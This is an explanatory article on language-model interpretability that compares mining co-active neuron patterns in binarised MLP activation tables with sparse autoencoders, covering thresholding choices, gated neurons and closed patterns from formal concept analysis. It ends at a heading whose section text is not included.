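# Mining patterns of on/off neurons to find features in language models, compared with sparse autoencoders

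## Neurons, features and two ways of looking for them

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers in the middle represent. Much of it looks for *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally and that a person could name, such as the text being in Korean or a parenthesis still being open. Two families of methods produce candidate features without anyone listing them in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a large dictionary of directions by gradient descent. Pattern mining reduces every neuron to on or off and searches for sets of neurons that are on together.

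### Inside one layer

For each token the model maintains a vector called the residual stream. A layer adds to this vector twice. An attention module brings in information from other token positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. With h for the residual stream entering the layer, and leaving out normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps as

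h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The neurons are inside the MLP. For GPT-2, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) gives the formula

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Neuron j takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function σ to get its activation. Row j of W_in determines which inputs turn the neuron on, and column j of W_out determines what it then adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 Small, an open model with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers and 3,072 neurons in each MLP. Its σ is GELU, which is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves strongly positive ones almost unchanged. A GPT-2 neuron is therefore roughly either off or on, so it seems reasonable to record only which of the two it is.

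Newer models such as Llama and Gemma have gated MLPs, which multiply two weighted sums together, so a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) handles this by treating each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign.

The function σ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the individual neuron a meaningful unit of the MLP. No such function acts on the residual stream. One could rotate that whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the computation, so there is no particular reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful. Pattern mining treats each column of its table as a unit, so it makes most sense on MLP neurons. An SAE can work on either MLP neurons or the residual stream.

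### Why single neurons mislead

The obvious way to look for features is to take neurons one at a time, collect the texts on which each is most active, and see what those texts share. This sometimes works, but often the texts share nothing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they are common. Geva and colleagues (2020), cited in the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, counted an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

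*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) put forward the best-known explanation, superposition. In this account, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than d features, some overlap, and reading one out picks up some of the others. This interference is tolerable as long as the features are sparse, meaning that each is present on few inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that with a nonlinear decoder, even a single dimension can carry two features if they are sparse enough.

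A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a layer could store its features in perpendicular directions that lie at an angle to the neuron axes, so that every neuron mixes several features. Bricken and colleagues show another way polysemanticity can arise. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and there are four equally common features, A to D, exactly one of which is present at a time and each of which is followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on two features.

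Barez and colleagues therefore still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Cammarata disputes it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread its classic evidence. The neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 had seemed nearly impossible to interpret. Cammarata finds that 99 to 100% of them are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. This result is for an image model, though the essay extends the argument to language models. The dispute matters a good deal for pattern mining, because a short list of neurons that are on would come close to describing the features if most neurons have a coherent job, but would capture very little of them if features are graded mixtures of hundreds of neurons.

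### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is a small neural network with one hidden layer, which researchers train on activation vectors recorded from the model. For an activation vector x it computes

z = f(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The encoder, W_e and b_e, turns x into a list of numbers z. The decoder, W_d and b_d, turns z into x̂, an approximation of x. The function f is typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a *latent*, and the matching column of W_d is that latent's direction in activation space. There are usually far more latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096 latents.

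With so many latents to draw on, good reconstruction by itself would mean little. Training therefore also pushes most of z to zero. The original recipe minimises, on average over the data,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' absolute values multiplied by a constant λ, and a larger λ gives a sparser z. Penalising the number of nonzero latents directly would be preferable, but that count is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Training could lower the penalty without making z sparser, by making z smaller and the columns of W_d longer, so researchers usually fix the length of each column at one. The penalty also makes latents too small even when the feature is clearly present, an effect known as shrinkage. Top-k SAEs avoid both λ and shrinkage. They keep the k largest entries of the encoder's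 output, set the rest to zero, and are trained on reconstruction error alone. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range for k.

A latent has a value for every token, which is zero for nearly all of them and otherwise measures how strongly the latent is active. An analyst can read the texts where that value is highest and guess what they share, or have a language model do this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a model write a description of each latent and then predict, from the description alone, how active the latent would be on other text. They scored each latent by the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. An analyst can also remove a latent's direction from the residual stream and see how the model's predictions change. When they did this for a latent that fires mostly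 on apostrophes, the prediction for the token "s" fell the most.

Not every latent is this clear. The latents in one of their dictionaries are listed in arbitrary order, and the first five scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The one labelled "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. A latent may therefore not correspond to a feature, and its label may be wrong.

### What pattern mining does

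Pattern mining starts from the same recordings. The analyst runs the model over many tokens, records every neuron's activation, and sets activations above a chosen threshold to 1 and the rest to 0. This gives a table with one row per token and one column per neuron. An algorithm then searches the table for patterns, which are sets of neurons that are all on in the same row. The number of rows where a pattern holds is its support, and the simplest search returns every pattern above some minimum support. If the analyst has a label for each token, such as whether it falls inside a quotation, the search can instead look for patterns whose rows have an unusually high rate of that label, which is called subgroup discovery. Either search normally returns far too many patterns, and the analyst still has to prune the list, read the tokens behind each remaining pattern, and test whether the pattern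 affects the model's behavior.

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, gives an example of a regularity such a table can contain. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, with a threshold of 0.1, neuron 2123 is on for 11.3% of tokens and neuron 2 for 78.3%. If they were independent, both would be on for about 44,200 of 500,000 tokens, but both are on for only 18,259. Balogh found this pair by comparing firing rates, not by exhaustive search, but "2123 on, 2 off" is the kind of pattern that a miner allowing "off" conditions would return, and that examining each neuron separately would miss.

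An SAE learns new directions and keeps magnitudes, while mining uses the model's own neurons and discards magnitudes. A latent with a ReLU is on when a weighted sum over all the neurons passes a cut-off, whereas a pattern of three neurons holds when each of the three passes its own cut-off. A latent can therefore combine weak evidence from hundreds of neurons, some of it with negative weight, which no short pattern can do. A pattern requires every one of its neurons to be on, but in a weighted sum one very active neuron can make up for two inactive ones.

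Balogh tested how much information is lost when magnitudes are discarded by comparing on/off values with full activations as predictors. The on/off values were as good at predicting whether a token needs the layer's nonlinear processing (79.2% accuracy against 78.8%), but clearly worse at predicting how large the layer's contribution would be (22% of the variance explained against 36%). One small model is weak evidence, but the loss is in the direction one would expect.

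### Four yardsticks

Of the measures for comparing the two methods, *completeness* is the most likely to cause confusion because it has two senses. In the first, a method is complete if it returns every pattern that meets the stated conditions. A mining algorithm that runs to the end can guarantee this. SAE training can't, because it produces one dictionary, and another random seed gives a partly different one. In the second, a set of patterns or latents is complete if it accounts for what the layer represents. Even an exhaustive search can't guarantee this, because the features may lie in the magnitudes that the threshold discards.

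Reconstruction error measures this second kind of completeness for SAEs. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) provides a measure for sets of neurons. Across ten million prompts, the researchers linked neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influenced the same predictions, then divided the resulting graph into groups of up to 128 neurons. They switched neurons off to test whether a group was both necessary and sufficient for a prediction within some of the layers it spans. For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group passed this test for at least one layer. These groups are closely related to mined patterns but not the same, because they are based on neurons' influence over the output and not simply on which neurons are active together.

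Whether neurons or learned dictionaries perform better can depend on the measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the most active neurons of Gemma 3 4B with transcoders, a variant of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from its input. After they fitted a simple linear correction, the neurons preserved the model's next-token predictions better than the transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output considerably worse. Some of what a learned dictionary reconstructs seems to have little effect on the model's behavior.

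*Redundancy* is how much the items on a list repeat one another. If ten neurons are on in exactly the same rows, all 1,023 of their non-empty subsets are patterns with the same support, even though they represent a single finding. Restricting the search to closed patterns, to which no neuron can be added without losing rows, removes this kind of repetition. SAEs also produce duplicate latents and sometimes split one feature among several. In a badly tuned SAE, another 10 to 50% of the latents can be dead, meaning they never or almost never activate.

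The *compute* needed to train an SAE can be estimated beforehand, though it may be large. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors for a single layer of 512 neurons. Mining requires no training, but the 3,072 neurons of one GPT-2 Small layer have 2 to the power of 3,072 subsets, a number with 925 digits. The compute needed for mining is hard to estimate in advance because it depends on how early the algorithm can rule out most of these subsets, which varies with the data and the threshold.

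*Legibility* is how easily a person can understand an item and predict when it will occur. A pattern has an explicit definition that fits on one line, but that line may explain very little if the pattern's neurons are polysemantic. A latent is defined by hundreds or thousands of weights, so people read its examples and label instead.

### Two lineages, and where SAEs stand

Pattern mining belongs to the symbolic side of machine learning. According to *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (2019), symbolic methods produce models by enumeration with pruning, and these models are easy to interpret and can use prior knowledge but cope poorly with noisy data. Ganter and Wille developed formal concept analysis (FCA), the mathematics of tables that record which objects have which attributes (*Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation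 of Simple Artificial Networks*, 2026). *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks* (2022) applies FCA to neural networks by thresholding neuron values to make such a table. SAEs descend from sparse coding. In the 1990s Olshausen and Field decomposed natural images into sparse combinations of learned elements and found a resemblance between these elements and cells in the visual cortex. Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input, which is too slow for language models, so an SAE uses a trained encoder instead. Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. established the approach on small language models in 2023, and by mid-2024 it had been applied to models with billions of parameters.

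Enthusiasm for SAEs has since cooled. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review two large evaluations in which SAEs lost to simple baselines, one on 113 classification tasks and the other on detecting and steering 500 concepts. After these evaluations, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025 the same team announced a broader turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Peng and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the failures all concern concepts named beforehand, and that SAEs remain strong at finding concepts nobody had thought to ask about. Pattern mining without labels would serve the same purpose, so the negative results don't settle how it compares with SAEs.

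Researchers are still developing SAEs, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new variant that averages over a whole turn of conversation. But there are now alternatives. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from that description. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from decomposing models completely towards research likely to help safety work within 6 to 18 months.

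The development most relevant to mining is a return to studying the neurons themselves. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement, and that neurons gave as sparse a description as SAEs did. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders and found that in late layers a large share of the active latents, often around half, each match a single neuron. In early layers the share is much smaller, and learned latents still do better on narrow concepts such as particular two-word phrases. Neurons also remain polysemantic. At a neuron's very highest activations, its examples were about as coherent as a transcoder latent's, but they were noticeably less coherent across the full range of activations. A high threshold for counting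 a neuron as on would therefore keep the coherent part of its behaviour and discard much of the rest.

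## Turning activations into a table of ones and zeros

A mining algorithm works only on the activation table, so later steps cannot recover anything the table leaves out. If a_ij is the activation of neuron j in row i and δ_j is that neuron's threshold, the table's entry is 1 when a_ij > δ_j and 0 otherwise. To fill in the table, the analyst has to decide which numbers to record, what a row stands for, where to set each threshold, and whether a neuron being off counts as a separate item. Discarding magnitudes makes the data much smaller. One layer of GPT-2 Small over 500,000 tokens takes about 6 GB as 32-bit numbers and 192 MB as bits.

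### Which numbers to record

Another advantage of MLP neurons over residual-stream coordinates is that "on" already has a meaning for them. This is clearest in OPT, a family of open language models whose MLPs use ReLU, because a ReLU neuron that outputs zero adds nothing to the residual stream. This let Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, study OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters using only whether each neuron was zero. In the largest model, they found 5,351 neurons that turn on for one to five particular tokens and almost nothing else. These tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather", so a 1 in the table is a nearly complete description of such a neuron's activity.

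A coordinate of the residual stream has no such resting value. Later layers use it in weighted sums, where −3 is as strong a signal as 3 and zero is just a number in between. Some coordinates are also large at every token. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026), a study of why neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output, excluded five such coordinates from its main measurements because they would have dominated the result. Thresholding one of them at zero would probably give a column that hardly ever changes. For mining the residual stream, it would work better to train an SAE on it and binarise the latents, which do have a natural zero.

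### What a row is

A token is the natural row, since the model computes one set of activations per token. For questions about longer stretches of text, such as which language a sentence is in, each row could instead represent a sequence, but this requires a rule for combining tokens. Suppose a neuron counts as on for a sequence if it is on for any token in it. A neuron that is on for 1% of tokens, independently of one another, would then be on in 87% of 200-token sequences. Two neurons could also be on in the same row without ever being on at the same token, so sharing a row would not show that they fire together.

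*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) includes the opposite rule as a baseline, counting a neuron as activated by a language if its value is above zero throughout every sentence in that language's dataset. Even this strict rule selects a large number of neurons, with a lot of overlap between languages. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) instead measures the share of each language's tokens for which a neuron is above zero. A miner can do much the same by keeping one row per token and labeling each row with the language of its sentence.

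The first token of a text should usually be left out of the table, because it can produce large patterns that reflect only its position. Voita and colleagues excluded the marker that begins each text from their search for token-detecting neurons because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons.

### Where to put the threshold

A threshold at zero needs no tuning and suits ReLU neurons that process one token at a time. A fixed positive threshold, such as the 0.1 that Balogh used on GPT-2, also removes activations too small to have much effect. But neurons have different scales, so 0.1 may be small for one neuron and large for another.

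A per-neuron quantile avoids the problem of scale. The analyst picks a share of rows, say 5%, and sets δ_j so that neuron j is on in the 5% of rows where its activation is highest. "On" then means "high for this neuron", and all columns have about the same support. But this rule discards how often each neuron fires, which is useful information. If a GELU neuron responds to one rare word that makes up 0.1% of tokens, 98% of its ones at a 5% quantile would be tokens without the word. A neuron that should be on for 78% of tokens would be on only for its highest activations.

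*Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (2020) uses a more elaborate rule for an image classifier. It fits a mixture of bell curves to the histogram of each neuron's activations and gives the neuron one bit per curve, so a neuron whose values fall into two clumps gets two bits. This makes sense when the clumps exist, but otherwise it is a complicated way to choose an arbitrary cut.

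### What zero means for GELU and gated neurons

Few current language models use ReLU. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), and *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU, a gated design, as the most common choice in newer models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3. SwiGLU relies on a function called SiLU or Swish:

SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t))

GELU and SiLU preserve the sign of their input, so a threshold at zero still separates positive inputs from negative ones. However, GELU outputs go as low as −0.170 and SiLU outputs as low as −0.278, and a neuron with a negative output still writes to the residual stream.

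For some neurons, the negative values matter a lot. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose inputs to the nonlinearity have a distribution far from a bell shape. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they replaced negative inputs with zero in the 1% of neurons per layer with the most unusual distributions. The models became clearly worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The same change to randomly chosen neurons did much less, and matching the overall damage took 20 to 50% of the least unusual neurons. So a 0 in the table is a fair summary of "below zero" for most neurons, but for a small group it merges values that the model uses to keep track of grammar. The combined effect across neurons also matters. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan gradually removed the negative side of SiLU during further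 training, the final loss was 0.165 nats higher for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.341 nats higher for Llama-3.2-1B, which raises perplexity by 18% and 41%.

Gated neurons add a second complication. Each has two input weight vectors and computes

a = SiLU(g) · u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_in · x

The sign of a depends on both factors, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain.

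| Gate input g | Linear input u | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, often large |
| positive | negative | negative, often large |
| negative | positive | negative, usually small |
| negative | negative | positive, usually small |

The condition a > 0 therefore includes both neurons with an open gate and neurons with a closed one. A gate output of −0.278 times a linear input of −2 is +0.56, which would pass a threshold of 0.1 even though the gate is closed. Gerstner and Schütze also point out that reversing the signs of both w_in and the output weights reverses the sign of a but leaves the neuron's effect on the model unchanged. Two networks that behave identically could thus have different activation tables, and chance during training determines which half of a gated neuron's strong activations counts as "on".

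One solution is to threshold the gate alone, as *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) does for Llama models. The gate's sign does not depend on the arbitrary choice, but it doesn't show which way the neuron pushes the residual stream. The resulting table is also dense. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found 62 to 83% of gates closed at a typical token across ten models, so in a layer of 10,000 neurons, about 1,700 to 3,800 would be on in a typical row. The alternative is to give each neuron two columns, one for a > δ and one for a < −δ, similar to the two units per neuron that Shabalin and Piotrowski used. This seems the better default for mining because it keeps the direction, gives the same pair of columns regardless of the arbitrary choice, and excludes most neurons with closed gates if δ is reasonably large.

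### Adding "off" items

In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, Hirth and Hanika give every neuron two columns, n for activations above the threshold and n̄ for activations at or below it, so a pattern can include neurons that are off. In one of their image classifiers, when three particular neurons were all off, the fruit in the picture was orange with a confidence of about 54%.

Off items are more informative for neurons that are usually on. An item that holds in a share p of rows carries −log₂ p bits. Neuron 2 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is on for 78.3% of tokens, so finding it off carries 2.2 bits, against 0.35 bits for finding it on. For a neuron that is on for 1% of tokens, an off item would hold in 99% of rows and carry only 0.014 bits. If every neuron has an off item, exactly half the table consists of ones, however sparse the neurons are, and the number of patterns increases.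 With 16 neurons, Hirth and Hanika's examples have about 130,000 closed patterns with off items and about 6,000 without. A sensible compromise is to add off items only for neurons that are on more than half the time.

The meaning of "off" also depends on the activation function. With tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, an off neuron has a negative output and contributes as much to the next layer as an on neuron does, whereas an off ReLU neuron contributes nothing.

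### How much survives thresholding in image classifiers

Hirth and Hanika tested how well thresholded activations preserve an image classifier's predictions. They used the last hidden layer, where this is easy to check. They made one table of the neurons' activations, with a row per image, and another of the weights from those neurons to the outputs, with a row per class. They thresholded both tables at zero and assigned each image to the class with the most similar row. Fidelity is the share of images for which this class matches the network's prediction.

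They first trained networks on Fruits-360, a collection of photographs of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables. They tried four activation functions and last layers of 16 to 512 neurons, and trained ten networks for each setting.

| Activation function | Fidelity with full values | On/off, 16 neurons | On/off, 32 to 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 98.3–99.8% | 94.3% | 97.4–97.8% |
| ReLU | 99.7–99.9% | 79.9% | 88.2–90.0% |
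| Swish | 99.5–99.9% | 77.1% | 86.7–89.6% |
| None (linear) | 99.9% | 55.5% | 64.7–81.5% |

They also tried thresholds at the mean, the median, each neuron's own median, and a value derived from fitted densities, but a threshold of zero gave the best fidelity throughout.

They then applied the zero threshold to 24 published models trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and fidelity varied widely. EfficientNet-B7, which uses Swish, scored 0.957. Among the ReLU models, VGG16 scored 0.552 and ResNet152V2 scored 0.000, although ResNet152V2 had scored 0.999 with full values. All eight Swish models scored at least 0.758, while twelve of the sixteen ReLU models scored below 0.04. In all 24 models, each class still had a distinct row of ones and zeros.

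Hirth and Hanika found that the rows in the table of weights are distinct, but this doesn't show that the images' activations remain distinguishable. With 1,000 classes and at least 1,024 columns, two identical rows would also be surprising.

Thresholding may have destroyed the information in the ReLU activations, or the information may have survived and the comparison with the weights may have missed it. The network scores class c by the sum over neurons of w_cj a_j. Replacing every weight and activation with +1 or −1 according to its sign turns this sum into the number of columns that agree minus the number that disagree, or n − 2d for n neurons and d disagreements. The class with the most similar row therefore has the highest simplified score. This works for Tanh, because a Tanh neuron that is off has a negative activation. A ReLU neuron that is off adds nothing to any class's score, but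 the comparison still counts it as evidence for every class with a negative weight for that neuron. Some of the loss under ReLU therefore comes from a poor match between the two tables.

The mismatch can't be the only cause, since the ReLU networks on Fruits-360 kept 80 to 90% fidelity under the same comparison. The difference is probably in how many activations lie above zero, which was roughly half on Fruits-360. The activations of ResNet152V2 average 94, compared with 0.68 for VGG16 and −0.04 for EfficientNet-B7. ResNet152V2 applies ReLU and then averages each channel over dozens of positions in the image, so the average is zero only if the channel was zero at all of them. Nearly every neuron would then be on for nearly every image, and nearly every image would be assigned the same class. VGG16 has no such averaging in its last hidden layer. If this is right, the table for ResNet152V2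 lost the information because zero was a bad threshold for it, and using each neuron's median as the threshold might have kept much more.

Other work on classifiers suggests that on/off states carry a lot of information. *The Sign Code* (2026) reports that the signs of the neurons are enough to recover a classifier's full accuracy with ReLU, SiLU, GELU and Tanh. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) finds that the on/off codes of ReLU networks are informative features. To test a given table directly, one can train a simple classifier to predict the network's own answers from it. If the classifier succeeds, the table contains the information needed to predict those answers. Thresholding can even help such a classifier. For five fruit classifiers with Tanh layers, Hirth and Hanika found that a decision tree reached 86 to 98% accuracy from the on/off tables and under 2% from the full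 values, possibly because thresholding puts weights and activations on a common scale.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Their MLP neurons have a separate value for each token, with no averaging, so the particular failure of ResNet152V2 is unlikely to recur. But identifying one of 131 fruits from the last layer is much easier than recovering everything a middle layer represents.

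### What is lost when SAE latents become binary

Apart from Balogh's comparison, experiments on language models have tested the effect of discarding magnitudes in SAEs rather than in neurons. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on SmolLM2, a family of small open models, and allowed each latent to be only 0 or 1. Most were transcoders with an added linear path from input to output. The encoder keeps the k largest latents, as in a top-k SAE, then sets them to 1. This last step has no useful gradient for training, so the researchers used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

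In SmolLM2-135M, replacing the original MLP with a binary dictionary raised the next-token loss more than replacing it with an ordinary one did. It is less clear which kind of dictionary is more legible. Quirke and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then judge from the explanation whether the latent was on at a highlighted token. Averaged over latents, the binary dictionaries did as well as the ordinary ones or better. When latents were weighted by how often they fire, the binary dictionaries often did worse. They included a few latents that fire constantly and have no discernible meaning. In one layer, the most frequent binary latent was on for over half of all tokens, while no ordinary latent was on for more than 10%. The researchers suspect that when low values are forbidden, the information a latent would normally hold in them moves into these very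 frequent latents.

They conclude that they "cannot recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes", though the evidence is somewhat more mixed. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary dictionary scored higher even with the frequency weighting (0.801 against 0.658), but this comes from a single training run. In the smaller model, simple classifiers that used a few latents to detect a concept did better with binary latents in three of the four layers tested.

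Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) are more positive about a different design in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They trained a binary autoencoder on hidden states from Llama 3.2-1B and 3B, with a penalty on the entropy of the latents over each batch, meant to stop latents from being on for a large share of inputs. At layer 11 of the 1B model, it had 5,464 active latents, against 3,417 for a top-k SAE of the same width. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a description of each latent and judged what share of held-out examples fitted it. The average share was 0.360 for the binary autoencoder and 0.440 for the top-k SAE. So the binary autoencoder produced more latents with some meaning, but they were less clear on average. At layer 5, the top-k SAE had more active latents as well.

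Cho and colleagues conclude that binarising loses no more information than the alternatives do. Their results support this for top-k SAEs, whose reconstruction errors were similar, but not for the ReLU SAE at layer 14, whose error was 0.00003 compared with 0.04 for binarising, although an SAE can also lower its error by being less sparse. When the researchers combined several bits into one graded latent, the error at layer 11 fell from 0.0110 with one bit to 0.0077 with two and 0.0066 with four, so two bits gave three quarters of the improvement that four did. A miner could imitate this with a low and a high threshold for each neuron, which would double the number of columns.

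To rank the latents active on a token, they also used how unusual each latent's state was for that latent. A latent that is usually on stands out when it is off. The same reasoning supports adding off items for neurons that are frequently on.

Neither experiment directly measures how much is lost by thresholding a model's own neurons. The loss is probably greater than with a binary dictionary, because the dictionary can adjust its directions during training to make up for the missing magnitudes, while the model's neurons are already fixed.

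### Checking the table before mining it

Columns that are nearly always on are the easiest problem to spot. If a column is on in 99% of rows, almost every pattern appears again with that column added, and ten such columns can multiply the list by up to 1,024. Restricting the search to closed patterns does not help much, because the longer version matches slightly fewer rows and so counts as a separate pattern. The analyst can find these columns by computing the share of ones in each column and listing those above, say, 90%, then either raise the threshold for each one or replace it with its off item.

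Dead columns contain no ones. In some layers of the largest OPT model, Voita and colleagues found that more than 70% of neurons never came on in over 20 million tokens. They found these neurons mainly in the first half of the network, and noted that some may respond to things too rare to have appeared. The analyst counts the ones in each column and drops every column with fewer than the minimum support. This loses no patterns that meet the minimum, since none of them could include such a column. If many columns are dropped, it is worth recording activations on a different kind of text, because a neuron that stays off on Wikipedia text may respond to code. A neuron that is off for a million independent tokens has a true activation rate below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the real bound is looser.

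Some columns vary a lot, but they follow the token's position in the text rather than its content. Voita and colleagues identified them by the mutual information between a neuron's on/off state and the token's position, with a cut-off of 0.05. An analyst can compute this from the table and each row's position, and should do so before interpreting any large pattern whose examples are puzzling.

Finally, the analyst checks whether the results depend on the threshold by mining the table at the chosen threshold, half of it and twice it, and comparing the patterns. If a pattern contains only on items, raising the threshold can only remove rows, so the overlap between its rows at two thresholds is the smaller support divided by the larger. A pattern that keeps most of its rows probably doesn't depend much on the threshold, but one that falls from 5,000 rows to 200 depends on values near it. A relation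 between neurons can also persist while their individual frequencies change a lot. Balogh found the same mutual exclusion in GPT-2 at five thresholds from 0.01 to 1.0, although the usually-on neurons went from firing on 79% of tokens to 23%. With a fixed minimum support, a miner could find that relation at one threshold and miss it at another, so a fair comparison has to adjust the minimum with the threshold.

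## Finding every closed pattern of co-active neurons

A mining algorithm could list every frequent pattern, meaning every set of neurons that are on together in enough rows of the table. Most of that list would be redundant, because every smaller pattern inside a frequent one is also frequent. Keeping only the closed patterns shortens the list, and an analyst can still work out the support of every frequent pattern from them. In a small example in *CFIRE* (2025), 19 frequent patterns reduce to 7 closed ones.

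### Two operators and a closure

Formal concept analysis uses two operators, one in each direction between neurons and rows. For a set of neurons P and a set of rows R, let

rows(P) = the rows in which every neuron in P is on

on(R) = the neurons that are on in every row in R

The support of P is the number of rows in rows(P). Applying one operator after the other gives the closure of P:

cl(P) = on(rows(P))

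The closure cl(P) contains P and any other neurons that are on in all of P's rows. P is closed if cl(P) = P. A closed pattern together with its rows is a formal concept, whose *intent* is the set of neurons and whose *extent* is the set of rows. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (Ignatov, 2017) traces this division of a concept into two parts to the Port-Royal Logic of 1662.

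The support of any pattern can be recovered from the closed patterns and their supports. By definition, every neuron in cl(P) is on in every row where P holds. Since cl(P) also contains P, it holds in no other rows, so P and cl(P) have the same support. Any other closed pattern that contains P has at most that support, because adding neurons can only remove rows. The support of P is therefore the largest support among the closed patterns that contain it. This also works for a list of closed patterns with a minimum support. If P meets the minimum, so does cl(P), which is then on the list. If no pattern on the list contains P, its support is below the minimum.

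*Enhancing Clustering* (2026) also proves that two different closed patterns never have the same rows. If rows(P) = rows(Q) and both patterns are closed, then P = on(rows(P)) = on(rows(Q)) = Q. So a list of closed patterns has no exact duplicates, though it may contain many near-duplicates.

### A table with six rows

Take four neurons, A to D, and six tokens.

| Row | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
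| t1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| t2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| t3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| t4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| t5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| t6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a minimum support of 3, eight non-empty patterns are frequent.

| Pattern | Rows | Support | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | t1, t2, t3, t4, t6 | 5 | B |
| A | t1, t2, t3, t6 | 4 | AB |
| AB | t1, t2, t3, t6 | 4 | AB |
| C | t1, t2, t5, t6 | 4 | C |
| D | t4, t5, t6 | 3 | D |
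| AC | t1, t2, t6 | 3 | ABC |
| BC | t1, t2, t6 | 3 | ABC |
| ABC | t1, t2, t6 | 3 | ABC |

Five of them equal their own closure: B, AB, C, D and ABC. A is not closed, but its support is the largest support of any closed pattern that contains it. Those patterns are AB, with support 4, and ABC, with support 3, so A's support is 4. The closure of A also shows that B is on whenever A is on, a rule that formal concept analysis calls an implication. The reverse is not true, because in t4 B is on but A is off.

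The closed patterns form a lattice. At the top is the most general one, the empty pattern, which holds in all six rows. Lines run down from it to B, C and D. Below B is AB, and below both AB and C is ABC. Removing the minimum support adds three more patterns, for a total of nine formal concepts: BD under B and D, CD under C and D, and ABCD at the bottom under ABC, BD and CD. Moving down a line adds neurons and loses rows, so the lattice orders patterns from general to specific. A standard SAE doesn't provide such an ordering for its latents. Two patterns meet at the pattern that covers the rows they share. For example, AB and C meet at ABC, which holds in t1, t2 and t6.

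### Listing closed patterns one at a time

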